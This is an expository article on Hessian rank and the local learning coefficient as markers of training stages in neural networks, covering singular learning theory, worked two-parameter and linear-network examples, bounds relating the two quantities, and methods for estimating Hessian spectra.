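# Hessian rank and the local learning coefficient as markers of training stages

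## Flat directions, the Hessian and the local learning coefficient

Hessian rank and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measure how flat a neural network's loss is around a given setting of its parameters. Researchers compute measures like these at many points during training because a change in flatness may mark when the network acquires new internal structure. Both measures concern *degeneracy*, the presence of directions in parameter space along which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all. The Hessian rank determines how many of these directions there are, while the LLC also depends on how flat each one is.

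### Training and its stages

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its *loss* is a number that measures how badly it does its task. For example, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is the negative log-probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each of thousands of steps, it makes the small change to the parameters that reduces the loss fastest. If a network had only two parameters, we could draw its *loss landscape*, with the parameters as map coordinates and the loss as height, and training would be a walk downhill. Real networks have thousands to trillions of parameters, so we can't draw their landscapes, but we still describe them in terms of slopes and basins.

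A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one step of training. A *developmental stage* is a period of training in which the network's structure or behaviour changes in an identifiable way, and a *stage boundary* is the step at which one stage ends and the next begins.

The formation of *induction heads* is a well-studied example. These are attention heads in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text contains the surname Dursley, which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head makes the model favour "ley" as the next token, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) how two heads in different layers do this together. A "previous-token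 head" records at each position which token came just before. The induction head then finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training using saved snapshots. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to predict late tokens better than early ones appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a bump in this window. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer by 19 "pseudo-parameters", three of which make up an induction head. The loss drops as those three grow, and training only those three looks much the same. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found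 that batch size and context size predict when the heads form, regardless of model size.

The loss curve needs no extra computation, but it is not a reliable way to find such a stage without prior knowledge of it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters. Previous-token heads formed from about step 6,500 and induction heads between about steps 8,500 and 17,000, but these boundaries do not stand out in the loss. A purpose-built score, such as how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, detects induction heads very well, but using it requires already knowing what an induction head is.

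A general stage marker has to work without that knowledge. It must change when the network's structure changes, change little the rest of the time, and take little enough compute to measure at dozens or hundreds of checkpoints. The second requirement is easy to neglect, because a number that changes constantly will also change near every known stage. It matters here because the LLC's record as a stage marker is still short. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the validation so far as preliminary and the networks as relatively small.

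### The Hessian, its rank and its trace

At a local minimum, a point with no lower point nearby, the loss has no slope in any direction, so its second derivatives give the first approximation of its shape there. The *Hessian* is the matrix of these derivatives. For a model with d parameters, it is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. A 3-million-parameter model has a Hessian with 9 trillion entries, so practical methods avoid writing out the full matrix. The Hessian's eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. Moving a distance t from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht². At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative.

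If a network has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁², the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Moving w₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, but moving w₂ by any amount doesn't change the loss, so the w₂ direction is called flat.

The *Hessian rank* is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, here 1. Subtracting it from the parameter count gives the number of directions that are flat to second order, here also 1. The *Hessian trace* is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 2. If the loss were 100w₁² instead, the trace would be 200 but the rank would still be 1, so the trace measures total steepness, not the number of flat directions. This distinction matters because much of the published criticism of "the Hessian" is based on experiments with the trace and the largest eigenvalues. Hoogland and colleagues criticize these measures and the rank separately. They say that the trace and the top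 eigenvalues leave out degenerate directions altogether, whereas the rank reflects how many there are but not how degenerate each one is.

Flat directions are common in neural networks. Levine gives a simple case in which one column of a weight matrix is zero, so the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely. The column holds a neuron's outgoing weights, and when they are all zero, the neuron's incoming weights have no effect on the loss. If such a neuron has 100 incoming weights, it accounts for 100 flat directions. Once training makes its outgoing weights nonzero, its incoming weights begin to affect the loss and the Hessian's rank can rise. This is the basic reason to think that rank might work as a stage marker, and it fits how *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) interprets the rank at a minimum, as the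 number of directions along which substantial change can occur.

Changing the loss from w₁² to w₁² + w₂⁴ shows the Hessian's weakness. The w₂ direction is no longer free, since moving w₂ from 0 to 1 now raises the loss by 1. But the second derivative of w₂⁴ at zero is zero, so the Hessian at the origin is unchanged. Flatness of this kind, whose degree second derivatives cannot measure, is called *higher-order degeneracy*.

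### Measuring flatness by volume

The LLC gets round this by measuring volume. Fix a small ball around the minimum, choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. (The loss here is the population loss, the average over all the data the network could meet and not just its training sample.) As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and it shrinks more slowly where the landscape is more degenerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in the limiting law

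V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

For two parameters the volume is an area, and one can work it out by hand.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the points whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

With the loss w₁² alone, the condition is that w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε, with no condition on w₂. On a square of side 2 around the origin this gives a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2. (A square serves as well as a ball here; the shape of the neighbourhood affects c but not the exponent.)

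With the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the region extends to ε^(1/2) in the w₁ direction and ε^(1/4) in the w₂ direction. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Rank | Trace | Low-loss area | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | πε | 1 |
| w₁² | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | about 3.5ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |

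The losses w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin but different λ. When the loss tolerance is cut by a factor of 16, the area within tolerance shrinks by a factor of 16 for the disc (w₁² + w₂²), 4 for the strip (w₁²) and 8 for the quartic region (w₁² + w₂⁴). In sums like these, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and each unused direction adds nothing, so 2λ behaves like an effective number of parameters. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the Hessian rank at a local minimum is never larger than 2λ. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time an already small tolerance is halved, which is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip.

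The logarithm appears when flat directions cross. Levine's example is the loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. The region where the loss is below ε is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of the axes. Its area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### Why "basin broadness" misleads

Basins of different widths can have the same λ. For the loss aw₁² + bw₂², with a and b positive, the region where the loss is at most ε is an ellipse of area πε/√(ab). Reducing both a and b from 1 to 0.01 makes this area a hundred times larger, but λ remains 1 because the size of the curvature affects only the constant c, not the exponent. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low λ as a broad basin. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) similarly argue in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that how the volume scales matters more than how large it is. Measuring the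 volume itself requires a different method, such as the local volume estimate in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025).

Because λ does not depend on curvature, it also stays the same under a change of coordinates. If w₁ is written as 10u, the loss w₁² becomes 100u². The network computes the same functions, but the trace of the Hessian is a hundred times larger. Lau and colleagues show that any smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies V(ε) by a factor that stays between two fixed constants, so the exponent does not change. They count this as an advantage of the LLC over Hessian-based measures, as do Muta and Imaizumi.

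The objection holds for the trace and the largest eigenvalues, but not for the exact rank. At a minimum of the loss, a change of variables turns the Hessian H into JᵀHJ, where J is the invertible matrix of first derivatives of the change, and multiplying by invertible matrices preserves rank. In practice, one can measure only the *approximate rank*, the number of eigenvalues above a chosen threshold, and rescaling a parameter can change this number by pushing an eigenvalue across the threshold.

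### Singular learning theory

The exponent λ comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2001 and set out in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Classical statistics works with *regular* models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best fit. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so it adds no information beyond the parameter count. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning that many parameter settings compute the same function and the Hessian at the best fit has zero eigenvalues. Watanabe proved that λ replaces d/2 in Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. It sets the complexity penalty in the free energy (the quantity by which Bayesian statistics ranks models),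 and the expected error on new data after n samples is close to λ/n. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model. Lau and colleagues restricted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting, so a checkpoint can have its own λ. The theorems apply to Bayesian learning, and it is an open question, as Levine says, whether anything similar holds for gradient descent.

### Checkpoints are usually not minima

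Everything above assumes a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is seldom one, since the loss is still falling.

The Hessian exists at any point, but away from a minimum its rank is no longer a reliable guide to how the loss changes nearby. At the origin of the loss w₁² + w₂, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as they were for w₁². Judging by the rank, there is again one flat direction, but the loss falls steadily as w₂ decreases. At the saddle point of w₁² − w₂², the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the rank is 2 and the trace is 0. Neither number shows that the loss falls as w₂ moves away from 0.

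The problem is worse for the LLC, because its definition fails. At least half of any square centred on that same saddle has a loss no higher than the saddle's own, so the low-loss volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, and there is no exponent to measure. In practice researchers estimate λ with a sampler, a program that moves at random through nearby parameters and records the loss. A sampler will run at any checkpoint, but it may be sampling a slope rather than a basin. Hoogland and van Wingerden warn that if it reaches points with a loss well below the checkpoint's, the estimate can be negative, even though the true λ never is.

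Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless obtained stable LLC estimates throughout training once they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint. They call it surprising that the procedure works far from any minimum, and they have no theory of why it does. They tentatively suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different landscape, where the current parameters are at a critical point.

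## Where the two numbers agree and differ in exactly solved cases

At a local minimum, the Hessian rank confines the LLC to a range. Let d be the number of parameters and r the exact rank of the Hessian of the population loss. Then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

The idea behind both limits is to add up each direction's contribution to λ. Each of the r curved directions contributes 1/2. Each of the other d − r directions contributes from 0, if the loss is constant along it, to 1/4, if the loss is quartic along it. The proof needs more care, because the loss of a real network is not a sum of separate powers. Neither limit depends on the trace or the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

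### Why the rank is at most 2λ

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) sketched the argument for the lower limit in a footnote to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Muta and Imaizumi later proved it as a theorem, assuming that the loss is *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series around that point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or GELU can meet this condition. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not meet the condition because it has a kink at zero. The theorem requires only a local minimum, so the network need not fit the data perfectly.

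The proof starts with a change of coordinates, which mathematicians call the splitting lemma. Subtract a constant so that the loss is zero at the minimum, and rotate the axes so that r coordinates, u, run along the curved directions and the other d − r coordinates, v, run along the flat ones. Now hold v fixed at some small value and look for the u with the lowest loss. The loss curves upward in every u direction, so there is exactly one such point nearby, and it moves smoothly as v changes. Together these points form the floor of a valley. If we measure u from the valley floor and stretch it suitably, the loss becomes

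loss = |u|² + R(v),

where R(v), the *residual*, is the height of the valley floor. The residual is zero at the minimum, and so are its first and second derivatives. It is never negative nearby, since no nearby point lies below the minimum.

The losses w₁² − 2w₁w₂² + w₂⁴ and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, and both equal w₂⁴ along the w₂ axis. They differ along the valley floor, where w₁ minimizes the loss for each fixed w₂. The first loss equals u² with u = w₁ − w₂², so its valley floor is the parabola w₁ = w₂². The loss is exactly zero along this parabola, which makes λ equal to 1/2. The second loss has its valley floor at w₁ = 0, where it grows as w₂⁴, and its λ is 3/4.

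The new coordinates do not change λ, because a smooth, invertible change of variables does not affect the exponent of the low-loss volume V(ε). Since R(v) is never negative, every point with loss at most ε also has |u|² at most ε. So u lies in an r-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), while v stays within a fixed region. V(ε) is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2). If λ were below r/2, V(ε) would exceed this bound for small ε, so λ must be at least r/2.

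The footnote by Wang and colleagues contains a slightly stronger statement. It uses a result of Watanabe's, that the coefficients of two functions add when the functions share no variables. Applied to |u|² + R(v), this gives

λ = r/2 + λ_R,

where λ_R is the coefficient of the residual. All disagreement between the two numbers at a minimum comes from λ_R. It is zero only if the residual vanishes throughout a neighbourhood, in which case the nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r and the rank equals 2λ exactly.

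### How far λ can rise above half the rank

The upper limit follows from the same coordinates. The residual R(v) has no constant, linear or quadratic terms. It also has no cubic term, because a cubic term changes sign when v becomes −v and would therefore make the loss lower than its minimum on one side. The Taylor series of R(v) therefore starts at fourth order or later, so near the minimum R(v) is at most C|v|⁴ for some constant C.

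The loss is therefore at most ε whenever |u|² ≤ ε/2 and C|v|⁴ ≤ ε/2. The points that satisfy both conditions fill a volume proportional to ε^(r/2) × ε^((d−r)/4) = ε^((d+r)/4). The region where the loss is at most ε contains all these points, so λ cannot exceed (d + r)/4.

In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (2026), Graziani proves this bound for polynomial neural networks, whose activation function is a power such as x². Graziani credits a more general version, for losses that are sums of squares, to a corollary in Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010). *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound for three-layer networks from several quantities, including the rank of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian at a perfect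 fit under the log loss.

Some models reach the upper limit of (d + r)/4. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) considers models whose predictions first change at order m along the flat directions, so that the loss changes at order 2m. If no movement along those directions cancels the order-m change, then λ = ½(r + (d − r)/m). Each curved direction counts as one parameter and each flat direction as 1/m of a parameter. When m = 2, λ equals the upper limit.

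One of Kurumadani's examples has two parameters and amounts to picking one of two coins at random, tossing it twice and counting heads. Both true coins are fair. The parameter θ₂ makes one coin more likely to land heads and the other less likely by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged. The probabilities of the three outcomes then change in proportion to θ₂², and the loss in proportion to θ₂⁴. The parameter θ₁ shifts the average directly, and the loss is quadratic in it. So d = 2, r = 1 and λ = 3/4.

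For a large model, the limits are far apart. With 50,000 parameters and a Hessian rank of 1,000, λ can lie anywhere from 500 to 12,750. The inequalities would even allow λ to stay at 12,750 while the rank rose from 1,000 to 25,500.

Accounting for symmetries narrows the range. A network's parameters can often move in some directions without changing its function, for instance when one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. These directions add nothing to λ, and Graziani leaves them out of d. If 40,000 of the 49,000 flat directions in the example were of this kind, the upper limit would fall from 12,750 to 2,750, which is still more than five times the lower limit.

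### The same Hessian with different λ

The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, so its rank, trace and largest eigenvalue are 0 in both cases. No statistic computed from the Hessian at that point can distinguish the two losses.

The λ values of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ differ by a factor of two. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, each direction adds 1/4, so λ = 1/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the region with loss at most ε surrounds them. On a square of side 2, its area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. This agrees with the rule Lin states, that λ for a single product of powers is one divided by the largest exponent. Dividing ε by 16 shrinks the low-loss area by a factor of 4 for the first loss and, as ε approaches zero, by a factor of 2 for the second.

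λ does not distinguish all shapes either. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along two lines that cross at the origin, while w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ is zero only at the origin. At that point, both have a zero Hessian and a λ of 1/2, and only their multiplicities differ.

The rule for products of powers matters because Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a change of variables can turn any analytic loss into a product of powers times a nonzero factor near each point. The Jacobian of this change can be zero at some points, so it also contributes powers. If a new variable has exponent k in the loss and h in the Jacobian, its candidate for λ is (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest candidate. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, setting w₁ = s and w₂ = st turns the loss into s⁴(1 + t⁴), with Jacobian s. The candidate is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, as before.

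With two parameters, we can find λ by an easier method. The exponents of each term give a point on a grid, so w₁²w₂⁴ becomes (2, 4). The Newton polygon is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of each one. If the diagonal from the origin enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ in suitable coordinates. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4. For w₁² + w₂⁴ it enters at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 3/4.

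The polygon gives the correct λ only in suitable coordinates. For example, the loss w₁² − 2w₁w₂² + w₂⁴ has the same polygon as w₁² + w₂⁴, which would give λ = 3/4. Substituting u = w₁ − w₂² turns the loss into u² and gives the correct value, 1/2. Earlier procedures for finding the right coordinates could run forever. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) gave the first deterministic algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables, with a bound on the number of steps. They applied it to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in each layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

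For models with more than two parameters, exact values of the local learning coefficient are known only for particular families. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and deep linear networks. The exact rank is much easier to find, since it takes only linear algebra once the Hessian is written down. Linear networks are the natural place to compare the two numbers because both have formulas there.

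### The same λ with different ranks

A linear network has no activation functions, so it computes a matrix product. Muta and Imaizumi consider one with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs. The weights into the hidden units form a 2 × 3 matrix Q, and the weights out of them form a 10 × 2 matrix P, for a total of 26 parameters. The task is to match a 10 × 3 target matrix T whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top left corner, so T has rank 1. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of PQ − T.

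One hidden unit is enough for this task. The first unit carries the signal from input 1 to output 1, and the second is spare. There are many ways to keep the second unit from affecting the output, and three of them are easy to compare:

| State of the second hidden unit | Hessian rank | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights in or out | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Outgoing weights only | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Incoming weights only | 21 | 10.5 | 21 |

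All three compute the same function and have zero loss.

The ranks can be counted on a 10 × 3 grid, with one cell for each entry of PQ. At zero loss, a small change in the weights raises the loss by the squared change in PQ. The Hessian rank is therefore the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter PQ to first order.

If the second unit's weights are all zero, only the first unit's weights can change PQ to first order. Its ten outgoing weights change the ten cells of column 1, and its three incoming weights change the three cells of row 1. The column and row share the corner cell, so the rank is 10 + 3 − 1 = 12.

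If the second unit now gets an outgoing weight to output 2, its three incoming weights can change the three cells of row 2. The first of these cells is in column 1 and was already counted, so the rank rises by 2, to 14.

If the second unit instead has an incoming weight from input 2, its ten outgoing weights can change the ten cells of column 2. One of these cells lies in row 1 and was already counted, so the rank rises by 9, to 21.

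This count matches a general formula in Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*. For this network, the formula gives 10 × rank(Q) + 3 × rank(P) − rank(P) × rank(Q).

The values of λ come from Muta and Imaizumi and can be explained by the residual. When the second unit's weights are all zero, 12 directions are quadratic and add 6 to λ, and another 3 are completely free. The remaining 11 are the second unit's 9 outgoing weights (a) and 2 incoming weights (b) that affect cells outside row 1 and column 1. Up to constant factors and a change of coordinates, the residual is |a|²|b|², which is zero if either group is zero. Keeping 2 weights near zero is a much weaker restriction than keeping 9 near zero, so it accounts for most of the low-loss volume. It adds 2 × 1/2 = 1, giving λ = 6 + 1 = 7.

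Once the second unit's outgoing weights a are no longer near zero, |a|²|b|² is quadratic in b, so the 2 incoming weights now count towards the rank. But λ is still 7, because those 2 weights already determined the volume law. If the incoming weights move away from zero instead, the 9 outgoing weights become quadratic directions and λ rises by 3.5.

The function a network computes therefore doesn't determine either number. A second example from Muta and Imaizumi shows this in a case where the two numbers agree fully. A linear network with layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units computes the zero function because one of its three weight matrices is zero. Their formulas give λ = 1, 3/2 or 5/2, depending on whether that matrix is the last, the middle or the first. The Hessian ranks are 2, 3 and 5, exactly twice as large. In each case, only changes to the zero matrix affect the loss to second order, and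 the other directions leave it unchanged.

### A sequence that resembles stages

Linear networks are also a simple model of learning in stages. Hoogland and colleagues note the established theoretical result that deep linear networks learn progressively higher-rank approximations of their data during training. To imitate this sequence, one can raise the rank of the target and compute both numbers at a solution for each target.

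A linear network with 10 inputs, 8 hidden units and 10 outputs has 160 parameters. If the target has rank k, the most degenerate solution uses k hidden units to fit it, and the weights of the other 8 − k are all zero.

| Target rank k | Hessian rank r | r/2 | λ_R | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 19 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 19.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 51 | 25.5 | 14.5 | 40 |
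| 8 | 96 | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The same grid argument gives the rank. The active units can change k rows and k columns of a 10 × 10 grid, which together contain 10k + 10k − k² cells.

For λ, the closed formula in Muta and Imaizumi becomes

λ = ½[k(20 − k) + κ],

where κ is the smallest value of j(10 − k) + (10 − k − j)(8 − k − j) for whole numbers j from 0 to 8 − k. Geometrically, κ counts the conditions that the spare weights must meet on the largest branch of zero-loss solutions through the point, and j is the rank of the spare incoming weights on that branch.

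For k = 0 the expression simplifies to j² − 8j + 80. Its smallest value is 64, at j = 4, so λ = 64/2 = 32. For k = 1 it is j² − 7j + 63, whose smallest value is 51, so λ = (19 + 51)/2 = 35. For k = 2 and k = 3 the smallest values are 39 and 29, so λ is 37.5 and 40, respectively.

The rank and λ both rise at every step, but by very different amounts. The first step raises the rank from 0 to 19 and λ from 32 to 35, or about 9 percent. The next two steps raise λ by about 7 percent each. When a new hidden unit becomes active, many directions turn from quartic to quadratic, and each of them adds 1 to the rank. These directions already contributed to λ through the residual, so λ rises only by the difference between their new and old contributions. In this sequence the exact rank is the more sensitive marker, and random errors of 10 percent in an LLC estimate would make the steps hard to distinguish.

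The width of the hidden layer, by contrast, affects λ but not the Hessian rank. With k = 1, reducing the hidden units from 8 to 2 lowers λ from 35 to 14, but the rank stays at 19 because spare units without weights never affect the Hessian. So λ also depends on how much unused capacity the network has.

The choice of solution matters as well. A network of the same shape with zero outgoing weights and full-rank incoming weights computes the zero function. Its Hessian rank is 80 and its λ is 40, the same λ as for the most degenerate solution with a rank-3 target. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that Aoyagi's standard formula for deep linear networks gives the smallest λ among all solutions, but does not identify the solutions that attain it or give λ at the others.

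The target changes along the sequence in the table, whereas in a training run it stays fixed and a partly trained network is not at a minimum. Suppose the target has rank 3, with three equal singular values, and all the weights are zero. The Hessian rank is then 48, where the table has 0. Singh and colleagues explain such extra eigenvalues by splitting the Hessian into two parts. The first measures how the outputs respond to the weights and is zero here. The second depends on the remaining errors and vanishes only when they do. For each of the 3 unlearned components, the second part pairs 8 outgoing weights with 8 incoming weights, and each pair produces one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The point is a saddle, so λ is not defined there. A training run from near this saddle to the most degenerate solution would take the rank from 48 to 51, a far smaller change than the table suggests.

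### Changes that each number can miss

At a minimum, the equation λ = r/2 + λ_R determines what each number can miss.

The rank does not change if only the residual changes. For example, if a quartic direction becomes completely free, λ falls by 1/4 and the rank stays the same. The rank would therefore not change during a stage in which a network becomes simpler in this way, by losing the last weak effects of some weights. The Hessian's trace and top eigenvalues at the minimum need not change either.

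The LLC stays constant if the change in λ_R cancels the change in r/2. This happens when the spare unit in the 3-2-10 network acquires outgoing weights, which raises the rank from 12 to 14. It is debatable whether a stage marker should respond to this. The network computes the same function throughout, with zero loss, so the rise in rank could be a false positive. But the unit's incoming weights can now affect the output to first order, so the rise might also be an early sign of new structure.

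The Hessian rank and the local learning coefficient can both return to their starting values if the network replaces one structure with another of the same size, such as a rank-1 map from input 1 with a rank-1 map from input 2. They also stay the same if the curved directions only become steeper, although this does change the Hessian trace.

Graziani proves that λ and the Hessian rank can keep their typical values even at singular points of the set of functions a polynomial network can compute. At some of these points, called nodes, separate branches of the set cross, and different parameter settings reach the same function along different branches. The branches meet only in the space of functions, and the parameters on each branch have no unusual neighbours. If every real parameter setting that computes the function has the largest possible derivative rank, λ and the Hessian rank are the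 same as at a typical point. In one worked case with 8 parameters after removing symmetries, λ is 4 and the Hessian rank is 8. At a cusp, by contrast, the derivative loses rank at some parameter setting. The Hessian rank drops there, and the upper bound implies that λ is also below its typical value.

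## How to count flat directions with the Hessian

In the solved examples, every eigenvalue of the Hessian was either exactly zero or clearly positive, so we could find the rank by counting the positive ones. In a trained network, the Hessian's eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, and few are exactly zero. We can instead measure the approximate rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above a threshold ε. (Here ε is a curvature, not the loss tolerance of the volume law.) It is hard to choose ε and to get a reliable count, since the Hessian is usually too large to store.

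### Small networks

For models with up to about 10,000 parameters, one can compute and diagonalize the whole Hessian. At 10,000 parameters, the matrix has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes in 64-bit numbers. Rounding errors turn zero eigenvalues into tiny nonzero ones, so even a rank computed from the full matrix needs a cut-off below which eigenvalues count as zero. Numerical libraries commonly use d × 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, where d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 parameters, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹² times the largest eigenvalue.

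Linear networks provide a test for the code, because Singh and colleagues have formulas for their rank. Suppose a network has L weight matrices, M hidden units in total and K outputs, and its inputs span s dimensions. Let q be the smallest of s, K and the widths of the hidden layers. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, which is nearly certain at random initialization, then under squared error

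rank of the output-response part = q(s + K − q)

rank of the full Hessian = 2qM − Lq² + q(s + K).

Only the output-response part of the Hessian remains when the network fits its data perfectly. Singh and colleagues proved the first formula. They proved only a slightly larger upper bound for the second, but that formula matched the ranks they computed.

For example, a linear network with layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units has 152 parameters, with s = 10, K = 4, M = 14, L = 3 and q = 4. The code should return a rank of 120 for the full Hessian at initialization and 40 for the output-response part. For the 10-8-10 network with all hidden units active, the first formula gives 8 × (10 + 10 − 8) = 96, which matches the grid argument.

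The rank is harder to measure in nonlinear networks. Singh and colleagues found that tanh and ReLU networks have many tiny eigenvalues that are not exactly zero, so counting every eigenvalue above rounding error overstates the rank. These eigenvalues contribute little to the curvature. In a small ReLU network, the team reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002 percent using only as many of the top eigenvectors as the formula for linear networks predicts.

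A threshold at rounding error also works poorly for finding stages. Singh and colleagues proved that in linear networks with square weight matrices, under some conditions on the data and the initial weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the rank of any weight matrix in finite time. Such a network can learn the components of its target one after another while the exact rank of the output-response part stays the same. Learning then appears as eigenvalues growing from very small to large, so detecting it requires a threshold well above rounding error.

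### Hessian-vector products

For larger models, one works with the Hessian only through its products with vectors. Let g be the gradient of the loss and v any fixed vector. Then

Hv = ∇(gᵀv).

To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, one takes the inner product of the gradient with v and differentiates the result. For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the gradient is (2w₁, 4w₂³). With v = (1, 1), the inner product is 2w₁ + 4w₂³, and its gradient is (2, 12w₂²), which equals (2, 0) at the origin. According to Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, this takes roughly as much computation as two gradients.

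Another method computes the gradient at two nearby points, θ + δv and θ − δv, and divides the difference by 2δ. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses it on language models with up to 100 billion parameters because it works when the parameters are spread over many processors. The paper reports typical errors of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. If the threshold is near or below the error, noise would be counted as curvature.

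Hutchinson's estimator uses these products to estimate the Hessian trace. It averages vᵀHv over many random vectors v, called *probes*, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the probe (1, 1) gives 6 and the probe (1, −1) gives 2, and their average is the trace, 4. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of probes. Wang and colleagues used 50 probes and 100 data samples for their Hessian traces, and report that changing these settings had little effect, except that lower values gave noisier estimates.

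Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The procedure, as given in *PyHessian* (2019), which describes a software package for such computations, starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian H and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the corresponding eigenvector, and vᵀHv converges to the eigenvalue.

Neither number is a count of flat directions, but methods that do count eigenvalues use both techniques.

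### Estimating the eigenvalue density

The Lanczos algorithm estimates the whole spectrum. It starts from a random unit vector and takes m steps, each needing one Hessian-vector product. This produces a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues θ₁, …, θₘ approximate eigenvalues of the Hessian, starting with those at the two ends of the spectrum. Each θ has a weight τ², the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of the small matrix, and the weights add up to 1.

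The weights make counting possible. On average, a random probe has a share 1/d of its squared length along each of the d eigenvectors of the Hessian. If 2 percent of the weight lies above ε, then about 2 percent of the eigenvalues do. Averaging over n probes gives

approximate rank ≈ (d/n) × (sum of τ² over all probes and all θ above ε).

Ubaru, Saad and Seghouane (2016), in *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities*, derive this formula.

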